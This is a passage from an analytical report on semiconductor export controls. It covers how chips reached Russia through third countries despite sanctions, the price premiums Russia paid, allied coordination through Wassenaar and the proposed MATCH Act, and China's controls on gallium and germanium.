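The newest studies seem to contradict this. *Russian CHP Imports Tracker* (Risinger and Hilgenstock, July 2026) reported that imports of high-priority goods had fallen by more than half "for an extended period" and had not recovered. The results differ mainly because the data differ. Complete Russian records are not available after 2023, so the tracker adds up what other countries report selling to Russia. The UAE publishes no usable figures, Kazakhstan's and Vietnam's are late, and any government worried about American sanctions has a reason to hide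 such trade. The countries that report account for 97% to 98% of Russia's total imports, so missing countries probably explain only part of the gap. The April edition found that reporting countries also show less trade than Russian customs recorded, and that China and Hong Kong were two important sources of the discrepancy.

For 2021 to 2023, the transaction records are the better evidence, and they show a sharp fall in chip imports followed by a near-complete recovery in value. The evidence for later years is less certain. *The Effects of Economic Sanctions on Russia* (Simola 2026) compares Russian import records with partners' export data for five goods, including processors and transistors. Both sources show lower trade in 2024 than in 2021, so a real decline in chip imports is likely, though the Russian records for 2024 have gaps.

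The Kyiv School of Economics (KSE) produced most of these figures. It campaigns for stricter enforcement, which gives it some reason to stress both that the controls work and that some goods still get through. It also publishes its methods and has revised its conclusions. The Bank of Finland, where Simola works, has reached similar findings about prices.

### The new routes

| Place that shipped the goods | Share of high-priority imports, 2021 | 2023 |
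|---|---|---|
| Coalition countries | 50.9% | 5.7% |
| Mainland China | 27.2% | 56.3% |
| Hong Kong | 14.4% | 19.3% |
| Turkey | 0.2% | 5.7% |
| UAE | 0.4% | 4.2% |
| Others | 6.9% | 8.8% |

These shares, from Hilgenstock and colleagues, describe only the final stage of the goods' journey to Russia. Bilousova and colleagues traced earlier stages for January to October 2023. Companies headquartered in the coalition were responsible for at least 43.9% of the goods by value, but factories in the coalition made only 20.9%, sellers there sold 9.7%, and ports and airports there dispatched 4.8%. For example, an American company might have a chip made in Malaysia and sell it lawfully to a distributor, and a Hong Kong trader might then sell it on to Russia without it ever passing through customs in the coalition.

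Chinese products replaced some Western goods outright. Before the war, China and coalition countries had about equal shares of Russia's reported imports of static converters, which change one form of electric current into another. By 2025 China supplied 95%. Chips were harder to replace. Hong Kong, a major re-exporter of electronics, became the largest reported source of Tier 1 goods, and Risinger and colleagues think many of these are Western chips resold at a mark-up. Hong Kong's monthly sales are still lower than what Dutch suppliers alone used to send. Re: Russia, an analysis site, similarly found that only $247 million of the $828 million in semiconductors shipped from China had China as the recorded country of origin.

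Chupilkin and colleagues measured the substitution by brand, using about 12 million customs records for 2022 alone. They compared Western brands with others, and sanctioned goods with unsanctioned ones, before and after March 2022. Direct sales of Western brands fell by about 70%. For industrial and dual-use goods, sales through intermediaries in neutral countries replaced about a fifth of the lost trade, and a switch to other brands replaced another 23% to 40%. Roughly half the lost trade had no replacement in these records. The records leave out most goods arriving through Russia's customs union with Armenia, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan, so the true replacement was larger.

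Emlinger and Lefebvre (2025), in *Working Around Sanctions. What Cost to Russia?*, found that non-sanctioning countries had fully made up for the lost exports to Russia in two thirds of strategic products. But this count weights small and large products equally, and a Chinese chip with the same customs code may not do the same job as the one it replaces.

Some goods reach Russia without appearing in its import records. Chupilkin, Javorcik and Plekhanov (2024) found in *Lost in transit and other ways of working around trade sanctions* that many goods declared as passing through Russia to a neighbouring country never arrived there. They also found signs that exporters described sanctioned goods as similar exempt ones. Risinger and Hilgenstock see little evidence that high-priority exports from coalition countries moved through the customs union at scale, with network equipment as the main exception.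 For chips, traders in China and Hong Kong matter far more.

### What Russia pays

Every intermediary takes a margin, and a shipment may pass through five of them. Bilousova and colleagues found that average prices in Russia rose 2.2-fold for Analog Devices chips and 2.6-fold for Texas Instruments chips. Monthly imports of Analog Devices chips were worth 162% more in 2023 than in 2021, but given the higher prices, that implies only about a fifth more chips. The number of Texas Instruments chips imported fell. Part of the price rise may reflect higher chip prices generally, or Russian buyers choosing more advanced models.

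Bank of Finland researchers have compared Russia with other buyers to separate its price increases from the general rise in prices. *From sanctions to price surges* (Korhonen and Simola, 2025) found that Russia paid higher prices for sanctioned goods even when they came from countries that had imposed no sanctions. *China Hikes Prices on Dual-Use Goods Exports to Russia* (The Moscow Times, 2025) reports the bank's estimate that Chinese prices for export-controlled goods rose 87% for Russian buyers between 2021 and 2024, compared with 9% for others. The value of China's ball bearing exports to Russia rose 76% while the volume fell 13%, according to Ukrinform's *China raises prices on military-related exports to Russia due to sanctions*, which implies that the average price roughly doubled (1.76 / 0.87 = 2.02).

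Risinger and Hilgenstock give a much larger figure, estimating that by 2025 Russia paid China about four times as much as China's other customers did for high-priority goods, a premium of about 300%. But across all its suppliers, Russia's premium over the world price was below 50% for most of the war and seems to have shrunk recently. Risinger and Hilgenstock do not claim that sanctions caused the premium, and Russia was already paying China a premium in 2021. Customs codes are also broad. If Russia buys server processors and another country buys cheap controllers under the same code, the Russian price looks inflated even if both pay the market rate. The Bank of Finland's figures are safer because they track changes over time, although a shift to more expensive models can distort them too.

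### Chips found in weapons

Ukrainian specialists take apart the missiles, drones and vehicles they recover and record the makers' names on the parts. By January 2024 Ukraine's anti-corruption agency had listed 2,797 foreign components. Of these, 2,007 (72%) came from American companies, 6% from Swiss companies, 5% from Japanese companies and 4% from Chinese companies. Analog Devices and Texas Instruments together accounted for 27%. Companies in coalition countries accounted for 95%.

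The list counts only the parts that investigators found and identified, which are not a random sample of what Russia uses. It classifies parts by the location of the company's headquarters, so a chip that Texas Instruments made in Malaysia counts as American. A part found in a wreck does not prove that anyone broke the law, because the company may have sold it years before the war. Hilgenstock and colleagues point out that the Chinese share could be small either because Russian engineers cannot easily replace the Western parts or because they have not needed to.

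Production dates help distinguish chips that Russia stockpiled before the war from chips it obtained later. In late 2022 the research group Conflict Armament Research examined cruise missiles fired at Kyiv and concluded from their markings that Russian factories had built them months after the sanctions began, but the factories could have used chips bought earlier. The chips themselves provide better evidence, because manufacturers often print the year and week of production on the package. YAC News' *U.S. chips made in 2026 found in Russian attack drone* (2026) reports that a Geran-4 drone shot down over the Kyiv region contained American chips dated March 2026. The report comes from a small outlet and concerns one drone. If it is accurate, the chips were made about eight months before the drone was shot down, so they could not have come from a pre-war stockpile.

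### Why ordinary chips are hard to deny

A weapon uses few chips compared with what an economy buys. At the end of 2023, the Ukrainian government estimated that Russia was making about 115 missiles a month. Suppose each needs 200 foreign chips at an inflated price of $50. A year's production then needs

115 × 12 × 200 = 276,000 chips,

which cost $13.8 million. Russia imported $2.3 billion of Tier 1 chips that year. A cut of 90% would have left $230 million, nearly 17 times as much as the missiles needed, provided that the arms factories had first call on it.

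This calculation understates how well sanctions can work in one respect, because factories need particular chips and a missile missing one of its 200 parts does not fly. Drones, radios and armoured vehicles need chips as well. Still, the industry makes roughly a trillion chips and other semiconductor devices a year, and many are sold through distributors to customers the manufacturers never deal with directly. Even before the war, Russia's share of the coalition's exports was so small that a missing consignment would not be noticeable in the trade statistics of China or Hong Kong.

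AI accelerators are easier to monitor. A few companies sell them, each one costs tens of thousands of dollars, and training a leading model takes thousands of them in one place, with a large power supply. Smugglers have still moved some to China, but a buyer that gets only 1% of the accelerators it wanted has a much smaller computer. Missile makers may need so few chips that 1% of their country's former imports is enough.

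Large, expensive equipment is not always easy to control. CNC machine tools weigh tonnes, yet they are the only tier that Russia has imported more of since the sanctions. Bilousova and colleagues tracked 38 important manufacturers and found that Russia's monthly imports of their machines were 88.3% higher in 2023 than before the invasion, although nearly all the companies were based in coalition countries. The EU widened its ban on such machines only in December 2023, and South Korea had not yet fully restricted them.

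### Neon and palladium

The coalition's chip companies lost little by giving up Russian customers. In early 2022 they were much more worried about two materials.

Neon makes up most of the gas in the lasers of DUV lithography machines. Steelworks collect it in crude form when they separate oxygen from air. Two Ukrainian companies, Ingas in Mariupol and Cryoin in Odesa, purified about half of the neon the world's chipmakers used, and both stopped work in the first weeks of the war. At the end of May 2022, Russia, a source of crude neon, began requiring special permission to export noble gases to countries it considered unfriendly.

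Neon prices rose several-fold, but no major chipmaker is known to have stopped production for lack of neon. After neon prices jumped in 2014, around the time Russia seized Crimea, many companies had built up stocks and found other suppliers. A plant with 60 days of neon in stock that lost half its supply could run for another 120 days. Chinese producers also sold more neon, and South Korean companies started purifying it at home. SK hynix said in October 2022 that it already got about 40% of its neon from domestic production. Demand for chips, especially memory, weakened that year, which made the shortage easier to manage than it would have been in 2021.

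Russia mines about 40% of the world's palladium. Chipmakers and electronics companies use it in plating, capacitors and the fine wires that connect a chip to its package, but carmakers use far more in catalytic converters. The price reached a record of over $3,400 an ounce on 7 March 2022 and was below $2,000 by the end of the year. Coalition governments had not banned Russian palladium. The London market stopped accepting newly refined Russian metal in April, but buyers could still get it elsewhere. The industry adapted when the neon supply failed, but the palladium shortage mostly did not happen, so the episode provides little evidence of how chipmakers would cope with one.

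### Pressure on third countries

Most goods were reaching Russia through countries outside the coalition, so its members targeted the traders there. On 6 October 2023, BIS put 49 organisations on the Entity List. According to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Adds 49 to Entity List for Sending Microelectronics to Russia* (2023), BIS accused all of them of illegally shipping American integrated circuits, including Tier 1 chips, to Russia. In the announcement, BIS (2023) also asked exporters for "extra caution" with customers abroad. A listing can cut off one trader's American supplies, but a replacement company costs little to set up.

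Banks are harder to replace. An executive order of December 2023 let the US government punish foreign banks that handled payments for Russia's arms industry, and the threat seems to have worked in India. Russia bought at most about $10 million a month of Tier 3.A goods from India in 2023. The figure rose to $69 million in June 2024 and $137 million in August, then fell to $7 million by September. In July the US Treasury had reportedly written to the Indian banks' association to warn its members. Risinger and colleagues attribute the fall to the American threat, and the timing supports them, although other sellers may have taken over the business. The order had no such visible effect on Chinese sellers' prices.

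In *Dual-use and arms trade controls*, the Stockholm research institute SIPRI reports that Western efforts to align arms embargoes on Russia became less coordinated in 2025 because of a change in US policy. SIPRI also describes states adopting their own national controls on dual-use goods because Russia was blocking additions to the Wassenaar lists. American enforcement against companies has been modest, with YAC News putting the fines for exports to Russia since January 2025 at $5.6 million across six companies.

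The EU and Britain continued to add names to their sanctions lists in late 2026. In October the EU sanctioned about 200 Russian technology and electronics companies, including subsidiaries of Element, the chip group that owns Mikron, according to CNews' *Под санкции ЕС попали «Аквариус» и «дочки» ГК «Элемент»* (2026). On 25 November it restricted trade with 15 more organisations linked to the arms industry, according to the Council of the EU's *Russia’s war of aggression against Ukraine* (2026). Kommersant's *Совет ЕС ввел санкции против двух входящих в «Ростех» предприятий* (2026) reports that they include a maker of electronic components in Voronezh and an institute that develops fuzes. Britain added 17 names on 2 December. Those listed in the FCDO's *Sanctions Notice* (2026) include CNC Plus, a Yekaterinburg company that Britain accuses of supplying goods or technology for the war.

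The United States has also kept its controls on Russia. In November 2026, Euronews' *США ограничат доступ Китая, России и Ирана к передовым ИИ‑чипам* (2026) reported American plans to limit Russian, Chinese and Iranian use of advanced AI chips in foreign data centres.

### Failure, or cost and delay

If the sanctions were meant to stop Russia from building guided weapons, they have failed. The Ukrainian government estimated that Russia produced about 50 missiles a month in 2022 and 115 a month at the end of 2023. Ukrainian specialists saw no clear sign that Russian engineers were replacing advanced Western parts with cruder ones, and some weapons gained new features.

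Defenders of the controls reply that output would have risen faster without them. KSE (2023) concluded in June 2023 that the controls were hurting but not stopping Russia's production of missiles, artillery and armoured vehicles. Russia's arms factories needed far more components after the invasion, so they may still have been short even if imports returned to their old level. Simola cites Russian surveys in which companies often said that substitutes, particularly Chinese ones, were of lower quality. Simola also cites research showing that companies dependent on imported inputs lost revenue and profit.

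The extra cost was small compared with Russia's military budget. If all of Russia's Tier 1 chips had risen 87% in price, the increase would account for about $1.1 billion of the $2.3 billion it spent on them in 2023. That is about 1% of its military budget that year, which was roughly $110 billion, and a government can pay that much more for a war it considers vital. High prices hurt civilian companies more, since they have to compete with arms factories for the same chips.

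Delay may have mattered more, especially in the spring and summer of 2022, but nobody has produced a convincing estimate of how many missiles Russia would have built without the controls. Russia's stockpile from late 2021 probably made up for some of the lost supply. The loss of TSMC is the clearest lasting effect, because Russia has found no other source of advanced processors made to its own designs.

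Simola suggests judging the controls by what would happen if the coalition lifted them. Russian factories could again order directly from manufacturers, at ordinary prices and with technical support, and rebuild their stocks of weapons and components more quickly. This would help Russia considerably, even though the controls have not been enough to stop the war.

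## 2022 to 2026: allies coordinate without a treaty

Russia was still a member of the Wassenaar Arrangement when the coalition cut it off from chips in 2022. The other 41 members could restrict their own exports to Russia without its consent, and most of them did. But the arrangement's control lists change only by consensus, so members could not add a new chip or machine unless Russia agreed.

The Wassenaar Arrangement's plenary in late November 2022 was its first since the invasion and, because of the pandemic, its first since 2019. The *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2022 Outcomes* (2022) reports only that work on the lists "progressed". Members have since agreed on modest updates, but SIPRI attributes the failure of several other proposals to a Russian veto.

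### What Russia blocked

The Arrangement does not publish failed proposals, so outsiders cannot list exactly what Russia blocked. The best evidence is the controls that other governments later adopted on their own. In November 2025 the EU added a "500" series to its dual-use list for emerging technologies that members of the export control regimes had not agreed to control. *EU updates dual-use control list*, a summary by the law firm Hogan Lovells, gives the example of entry 4A506, which covers quantum computers.

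The University of Liège's *Publication of the updated Annex I to Regulation 2021/821 for 2025* lists the subjects of the whole update. Those closest to chipmaking are:

- machines for lithography, for etching and for laying down material one layer of atoms at a time;
- scanning electron microscopes, which chipmakers use to inspect their work;
- masks for EUV lithography and the thin films that keep dust off them;
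- field-programmable logic devices, chips whose circuits the customer sets after manufacture;
- electronic parts and test equipment that work at the very low temperatures many quantum computers need.

Some of these entries may be changes that Wassenaar members had agreed on in 2024, because the EU published both kinds together. An American rule from September 2024 helps separate them. BIS used it to put its own controls on quantum computers, low-temperature chip testers, certain etching machines and electron microscopes, and the technology for gate-all-around transistors, the newest type. BIS would have had little reason to act alone if Wassenaar had already listed these items. The items that appear in both the American rule and the EU update are therefore the ones Russia is most likely to have vetoed.

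The December 2025 plenary did change the lists. According to the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025), members updated entries on lasers, imaging sensors and cameras, seabed surveying equipment, parachutes and paragliders, and ceramic composites. They removed some temperature sensors and some underwater lights and viewing systems that no longer had military significance. The statement doesn't mention chips or chipmaking machines, but it gives only examples of the changes. The next plenary was due in Vienna in December 2026, and no result had appeared by 9 December.

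The consensus rule also limits what Russia can do. Russia can keep a new machine off the list, but it can't remove EUV lithography, which members listed long before the war. It also can't stop a member from controlling an unlisted item under national law.

American and European officials discussed in January 2024 whether to exclude Russia from the Wassenaar export control regime or carry on without it, an idea known as "Wassenaar minus one". WorldECR's *US, allies explore Russia's exclusion from Wassenaar export control regime* (2024) explains that Russia would have to vote for its own removal. Russia also has reasons to stay, since membership gives it status and a way to protect its interests. The other members could leave and form a new group, but India and Turkey, which did not join the sanctions on Russia, might object to new controls in that group too. SIPRI found no serious effort in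 2025 to dismantle the existing regimes.

Even without Russia, Wassenaar would have been poorly suited to restricting chip exports to China, because its founding document rules out targeting any state and adding an item to its control list can take up to three years even when nobody objects. The United States has also become a less active member. *New Momentum, Old Problems*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), reports that BIS has restricted staff travel to Wassenaar meetings, cut back contacts with foreign governments and lost some of its most experienced negotiators.

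### Matching lists outside Wassenaar

Several governments responded to the veto by writing the missing entries into national law. Hogan Lovells names France, the Netherlands, Spain, Italy, Germany, Finland and Sweden. Britain and Canada introduced similar controls in 2024. The European lists differed in wording, legal form and coverage, so a company could need a licence to export a machine from one EU country but not from its neighbour.

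In September 2024, BIS gave other governments a reason to match new American controls by creating a licence exception for countries with equivalent ones. The exception applies item by item. For example, an American company can usually ship a newly controlled etching machine to Japan without applying for a licence if BIS has recognised Japan's control on that type of machine as equivalent; otherwise it must apply. BIS can add or remove countries without consulting anyone, so the countries coordinate their controls without an agreement that any government could enforce.

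The EU update of 2025 has more legal force because it is an EU regulation, which binds all 27 member states. The European Commission adopted it on 8 September, the European Parliament and the member states had two months to object, and it took effect on 15 November. A company anywhere in the EU now needs authorisation to export a listed machine, and the Netherlands quickly amended its national rules to remove the overlap. But national officials still decide on each application, and the regulation does not require them to refuse Chinese buyers.

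The Commission announced another update on 14 September 2026. The Brussels Times' *EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential* (2026) reports that the update adds equipment for making and inspecting EUV masks, single-wafer cleaning machines and some advanced computing chips. The update combines decisions that the regimes took in 2025 with other commitments that EU governments had accepted within Wassenaar. The chipmaking items probably come from those other commitments, since the 2025 plenary statement does not mention any.

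### The Netherlands, Japan and the 2023 understanding

The most important allied controls on chipmaking machines began with a 2018 order, not with a list that Russia had blocked. SMIC, China's largest foundry, ordered an EUV machine from ASML, which needed a Dutch licence because EUV was already on the Wassenaar list. The Star cites a Reuters report that Washington campaigned against the licence on security grounds. The Dutch government withheld the licence, and SMIC never received the machine. The United States had to persuade an ally to get the result that a CoCom veto would have given it.

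ASML's DUV immersion machines were harder to stop because they fell outside the Wassenaar list. The list then covered a lithography machine if its light had a wavelength shorter than 193 nm, or if it could print features of 45 nm or less. Officials calculated the feature size with a formula:

feature size = wavelength × 0.35 / numerical aperture,

where the numerical aperture describes how wide a cone of light the lens can gather. EUV light has a wavelength of 13.5 nm, so EUV machines met the first test easily. The immersion machines use light of exactly 193 nm and have a numerical aperture of 1.35, which gives

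193 × 0.35 / 1.35 = 50 nm.

They therefore met neither test, although repeated exposure lets them print much finer patterns.

After BIS restricted exports of American chipmaking equipment to China in October 2022, Chinese plants could still buy from Dutch and Japanese suppliers. A US official told Reuters at the time that the controls would become less effective if other countries did not join. In late January 2023, American, Dutch and Japanese officials reached an understanding in Washington. The governments have never published a text of the understanding. It created no known treaty obligation, and each country acted under its own law.

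Both allies announced their plans that March. Japan required licences for 23 types of equipment from July, under a foreign trade law first passed in 1949. The Netherlands published a regulation on advanced chipmaking equipment in June and applied it from September. It based the regulation on Article 9 of the EU's dual-use regulation, which lets a member state control unlisted items for reasons of public security or human rights. These two rules show that both countries can control items outside Wassenaar, although *New Momentum, Old Problems* maintains that neither can.

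The delay helped Chinese buyers. Chinese imports of chipmaking equipment rose from $2.9 billion in June and July 2022 to $5 billion in the same months of 2023, according to a Financial Times analysis of customs data cited in CSIS's *Understanding U.S. Allies’ Current Legal Authority to Implement AI and Semiconductor Export Controls*. Most of the machines came from the Netherlands and Japan. Some of the 72% increase was ordinary growth, since Chinese companies were also building plants for older chips. But the allies gave buyers four to six months' notice, while most of the American rule took effect with two weeks' notice or less.

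The Dutch and Japanese rules were also milder. Japan, unlike the United States, reportedly chose not to presume that export license applications would be refused. Kevin Wolf, a former head of export administration at the US Commerce Department, told a Senate committee in February 2023 that the deal would leave three gaps. He said Dutch and Japanese citizens could still support advanced chipmaking in China, neither country would adopt anything like the US Entity List, and neither would specifically control supplies to Chinese companies that build chipmaking machines.

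### Older machines and servicing

The Dutch rule of 2023 covered immersion machines that could align one layer on another to within 1.5 nm. That October the United States claimed control over less accurate machines, with errors of up to 2.4 nm, if they contained any American parts and were going to an advanced Chinese plant. ASML then had to apply to Washington to export those machines from the Netherlands. In September 2024 the Dutch government regained the decision by extending its own licensing to the two models affected, the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i, so ASML could apply in The Hague again. The Dutch government added more measuring and inspection equipment to its controls in April 2025.

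Chinese companies could still buy older machines for plants that make simpler chips. These sales are hard for export officials to control because a company with several plants can buy a machine for an older plant and later move it, or use it to free a better machine for advanced work.

The allies' controls also leave a gap in servicing. The American rule restricts people as well as goods, but Dutch and Japanese controls mainly cover goods, software and technology. They can block a listed spare part or software update, but a Dutch engineer who travels to a Chinese plant and uses nothing listed may need no licence. CSIS says both governments have quietly limited what their companies supply and service at advanced Chinese plants, partly to avoid Chinese retaliation. Because of this discretion, outsiders cannot easily judge how much servicing continues.

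### What allied laws can copy

CSIS compared the American controls with the powers of the main allied suppliers. Most allied systems grew out of the export control regimes and their focus on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons.

| American control | What allied governments can do |
|---|---|
| Licence for a listed chip or machine | Can add items outside the regimes |
| Entity List | EU states have no equivalent and must use sanctions; Japan, South Korea and Taiwan have narrower powers |
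| Licence for any item that helps make advanced chips | Generally limited to WMD and certain military uses |
| Limits on what citizens may do abroad | Export law covers WMD only; South Korea and Taiwan also use other laws |
| Foreign direct product rule | No meaningful equivalent |
| Ban on advanced chips for the whole of China | None, with a partial exception for Taiwan |

The lack of a foreign direct product rule matters when a company can move production abroad. A World Bank analysis cited by CSIS found that after Japan restricted chemical exports to South Korea in 2019, Japanese firms shifted production to their subsidiaries there. A Dutch or Japanese equipment maker with a plant in a third country might do something similar.

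The difference comes partly from how governments interpret similar laws. The American restriction on citizens' work also began as a measure against weapons of mass destruction. In 2022 BIS extended it to chipmaking on the grounds that advanced chips "could involve" support for such weapons, but allied governments have not accepted that reasoning. South Korea has instead used a law against leaking industrial technology to stop its companies from transferring know-how to China, even without a link to weapons.

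Allied governments could also ask their parliaments for broader powers. CSIS concludes that gaps in the law do not fully explain why the allies moved slowly, since once the Dutch and Japanese governments decided to act, they used powers they already had. It leaves open whether the main cause was poor American diplomacy or a lack of political will.

### Pax Silica and the trade deals

The Trump administration has sought broader promises on technology. In December 2025 it launched the Pax Silica Declaration, a political statement on securing the AI supply chain from minerals to data centres. Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Britain, Israel and Australia were among the first signatories. The Netherlands attended the launch but did not sign at the time. Signatories commit to cooperate and to protect sensitive technology from countries of concern. The declaration is not a treaty and has no control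 list, so a signatory could license the export of a machine to China without breaking a legal duty.

Recent American trade deals also mention export controls, with varying legal force:

| Deal | Promise | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| US–UK Economic Prosperity Deal, May 2025 | Cooperate on export controls and investment security | None; the text describes itself as not legally binding |
| US–EU joint statement, August 2025 | The EU plans to buy American AI chips and align its technology security requirements with American ones | Political commitment |
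| US agreements with Malaysia and Cambodia, October 2025 | Cooperate with Washington on controlling sensitive technology | Written as binding agreements, which take effect once each side completes its domestic procedures |

The Southeast Asian agreements come closest to a treaty duty to align export controls. But they are bilateral agreements covering trade as a whole, and neither country makes advanced lithography machines. They matter more for stopping diversion, because Malaysia packages many chips and hosts large data centres. They set up no court to hear complaints, so Washington's practical remedy is to raise tariffs. A government that aligns its controls under these terms does so in return for access to the American market, much as CoCom's early members had American aid to consider.

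### The MATCH Act

In April 2026 members of both parties in Congress proposed the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act, which would give allies a deadline. Congress would join the Commerce Department in setting chip controls, and presidents could no longer relax those set by Congress at will. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Bipartisan Bill Targets China’s Access to U.S. Semiconductor Technology*, the bill's sponsors want to stop five Chinese companies (SMIC, Huawei, Hua Hong and the memory makers CXMT and YMTC) from buying equipment for older plants and later using it in advanced ones.

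AIP's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act of 2026* (2026) records that the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced the bill on 22 April. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026), the text offered to the committee, sets out this procedure:

1. Within 90 days of the law's enactment, American agencies identify "key chokepoint" equipment and the most important advanced chip plants in China and other countries of concern. To decide what is a chokepoint, they consider whether any such country makes a comparable machine in high volume.
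2. From the first day, they also press allied supplier countries to control that equipment for the whole of each country of concern, to refuse nearly all supplies to the listed plants by default and to require licences for servicing there.
3. By day 240 they either certify to Congress that every allied supplier has done so or name those that have not. The Commerce Department can extend the deadline once, by up to 60 days, if an ally is taking steps that the department can verify.
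4. The department must then apply American controls to exports from the countries named.

Those controls would cover any foreign item containing controlled American content, however little, instead of applying the usual 25% minimum. They would also cover items with chips presumably made using American technology. CSIS observes that a similar American rule from December 2024 treats practically every chip in the world as American in origin. On that reading, one ordinary controller chip could bring a Dutch lithography machine worth tens of millions of dollars under US law.

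If an ally later adopted matching rules, the United States could lift its own for that ally's exporters. If Washington then concluded that the ally had weakened its rules in practice, for example by granting too many licences, it would have to restore the American rules within 60 days. The law would expire after five years under the committee text, although ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* describes the bill as making American policy almost immutable. The deadline for allies has varied. It was 150 days in the April press coverage, 240 in the committee text, and 150 again in the version under negotiation in November, according to *Dutch minister says US chip curbs bill puts Europe at a disadvantage* (Stan, 2026).

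Supporters argue that China is exploiting differences between allied rules, and that American toolmakers lose sales to foreign competitors while China still gets the tools. Slow coordination in 2023 let Chinese companies stock up, which gives supporters a case for a deadline. CSIS estimates that China makes about 1% of the lithography equipment it needs, so it would have difficulty replacing imports quickly after a complete allied cut-off.

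The cost to the Netherlands could be large. China provided 27% of ASML's revenue in 2025, according to CSIS, and IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) estimates that up to $9 billion in sales is at risk. Japanese companies such as Nikon, Canon and Tokyo Electron could also lose business. CSIS expects memory prices to rise too, because CXMT and YMTC rely heavily on ASML's machines and memory is already scarce worldwide. It warns that a ban would speed up China's effort to build its own tools. China already told its chipmakers in December 2025 to buy at least half their equipment domestically.

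The Dutch government began lobbying against the bill in the first half of the year. NL Times' *Dutch government irritated by U.S. plans for new ASML export restrictions* (2026) describes a ministerial visit to Washington in June, the second within a short period. On 26 November the trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament that the bill went "way too far" and that he would ask the American government not to enforce it. Four days later Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden backed the Dutch position at a meeting of EU trade ministers. Xinhua's *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026), citing Politico, quotes the EU trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič: "Controls between allies must be agreed, not imposed."

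The European objection is more about who decides on controls than whether to have them. Šefčovič offered closer coordination, and the Netherlands has tightened its rules several times since 2023. But with coordination alone, each government could still adopt weaker controls than Washington wants, and the bill's sponsors intend to prevent that.

In early December Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator, called the MATCH Act too broad and thought it might slip to 2027, according to IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026). But on 9 December The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) reported that the House had included the act, along with two bills on AI chips, in its final version of the annual defence bill, and that Congress was on track to pass the defence bill in the coming days. Sjoerdsma was due in Washington that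 day for two days of talks.

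## 2019 to 2026: China and other states cut supplies

China refines most of the world's rare earths, produces 99% of new gallium and packages huge numbers of the cheap chips that car factories need. Since 2023 it has withheld all three. It cannot do the same with EUV machines or leading AI accelerators, because it makes neither at the level of its rivals. A study for the Dutch government by Qiao-Franco, Creemers and colleagues (2026) notes that Chinese controls often cover minerals and processing technology near the start of the supply chain, which other governments tended to overlook.

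### Legal tools with American models

In May 2019, the month BIS put Huawei on the Entity List, China's Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) announced a list of its own, which WilmerHale (2020) describes as a countermeasure to American action against Huawei and other Chinese companies. MOFCOM's *Provisions on the Unreliable Entity List*, issued in September 2020, let China list a foreign company for endangering its sovereignty, security or development interests. China can also list a company that seriously damages a Chinese company by cutting off normal dealings with it in violation of "normal market transaction principles". This second ground arguably covers a chip supplier that stops selling to Huawei on US government orders. China can bar listed companies from trading with it or investing there.

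China was slow to use the list. It added the first companies, the American arms makers Lockheed Martin and Raytheon Missiles & Defense, in 2023. SIPRI counts four additions in 2024 and more than 50 in 2025.

The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress (NPC), China's legislature, passed a general law in October 2020. The NPC Standing Committee's *Export Control Law of the People's Republic of China* (2020) allows officials to:

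- control an unlisted item temporarily, for up to two years at a time (Article 9);
- ban exports of an item to a particular country, organisation or person (Article 10);
- punish people and organisations abroad whose breaches endanger China's security or interests (Article 44);
- take countermeasures against a country that harms China by "abusing export control measures" (Article 48).

Article 48 makes retaliation an explicit purpose of the law. American export control law has no such clause, although American officials have also traded away controls in negotiations.

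The State Council's *Regulation of the People's Republic of China on Export Controls* (2024), in force since 1 December 2024, tightened control over foreign-made goods. Article 49 lets MOFCOM apply Chinese rules when someone abroad transfers specified Chinese goods, dual-use goods that contain them, or dual-use goods made abroad with specified Chinese technology. The last two powers resemble the American de minimis and foreign direct product rules. SIPRI notes that only the United States had previously claimed such reach, and that China had strongly criticised it for doing so.

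The same regulation gives MOFCOM 45 working days, or about nine weeks, to decide on a licence. Time spent consulting experts or inspecting the buyer does not count, and there is no deadline for exports important enough to go to the State Council. A factory with 30 days of stock can therefore run out before a decision is due.

Chinese companies also need approval before they accept an inspection by a foreign government, as the University of Cologne (2026) explains. This makes it harder for BIS to check what a Chinese buyer has done with an American chip.

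### Gallium and germanium

Gallium is mostly a by-product of processing aluminium ore. Chipmakers combine it with arsenic or nitrogen to make chips that handle radio signals, light or high voltages, including those in military radar. Germanium goes into fibre-optic cables, infrared lenses and solar cells. The processors in AI accelerators are made of silicon, so a gallium shortage would affect them mainly through other equipment, such as the power electronics in data centres.

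On 3 July 2023, three days after the Dutch government published its rule on chipmaking equipment, China announced that exporters would need licences for gallium and germanium. The requirement covered eight gallium and six germanium products from 1 August, according to Mining.com's *China's germanium, gallium ban could cost the US $3.4 billion*. Chinese customs recorded no exports of either metal in August, as exporters waited for licences. Officials later approved most applications, but every shipment needed a committed final user. According to the US Geological Survey's *Gallium* (2025), this requirement made it difficult to rebuild stocks outside China.

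On 3 December 2024, the day after BIS announced its controls on high-bandwidth memory, China banned exports of gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials to the United States "in principle". It also banned sales of any dual-use item to American military users and threatened anyone in a third country who passed the goods on.

Schnebele (2026), in *Gallium*, gives these figures for American imports:

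| | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gallium metal, kg | 11,400 | 11,400 | 11,000 | 25,000 |
| Average import price of metal, $ per kg | 432 | 365 | 439 | 580 |
| Gallium arsenide wafers, tonnes | 424 | 163 | 152 | 110 |

American imports of gallium metal more than doubled in the year of the ban. Buyers turned to Germany, Japan, Taiwan, South Korea and Slovakia, which mostly recover gallium from chip factory waste. That gallium originally came from China, so these sources cannot replace Chinese supply for long. Some Chinese suppliers also evaded the ban by mislabelling gallium and shipping it through third countries. Wafer imports fell, but the steepest drop came in 2023 and probably had other causes too, since the licences started only that August.

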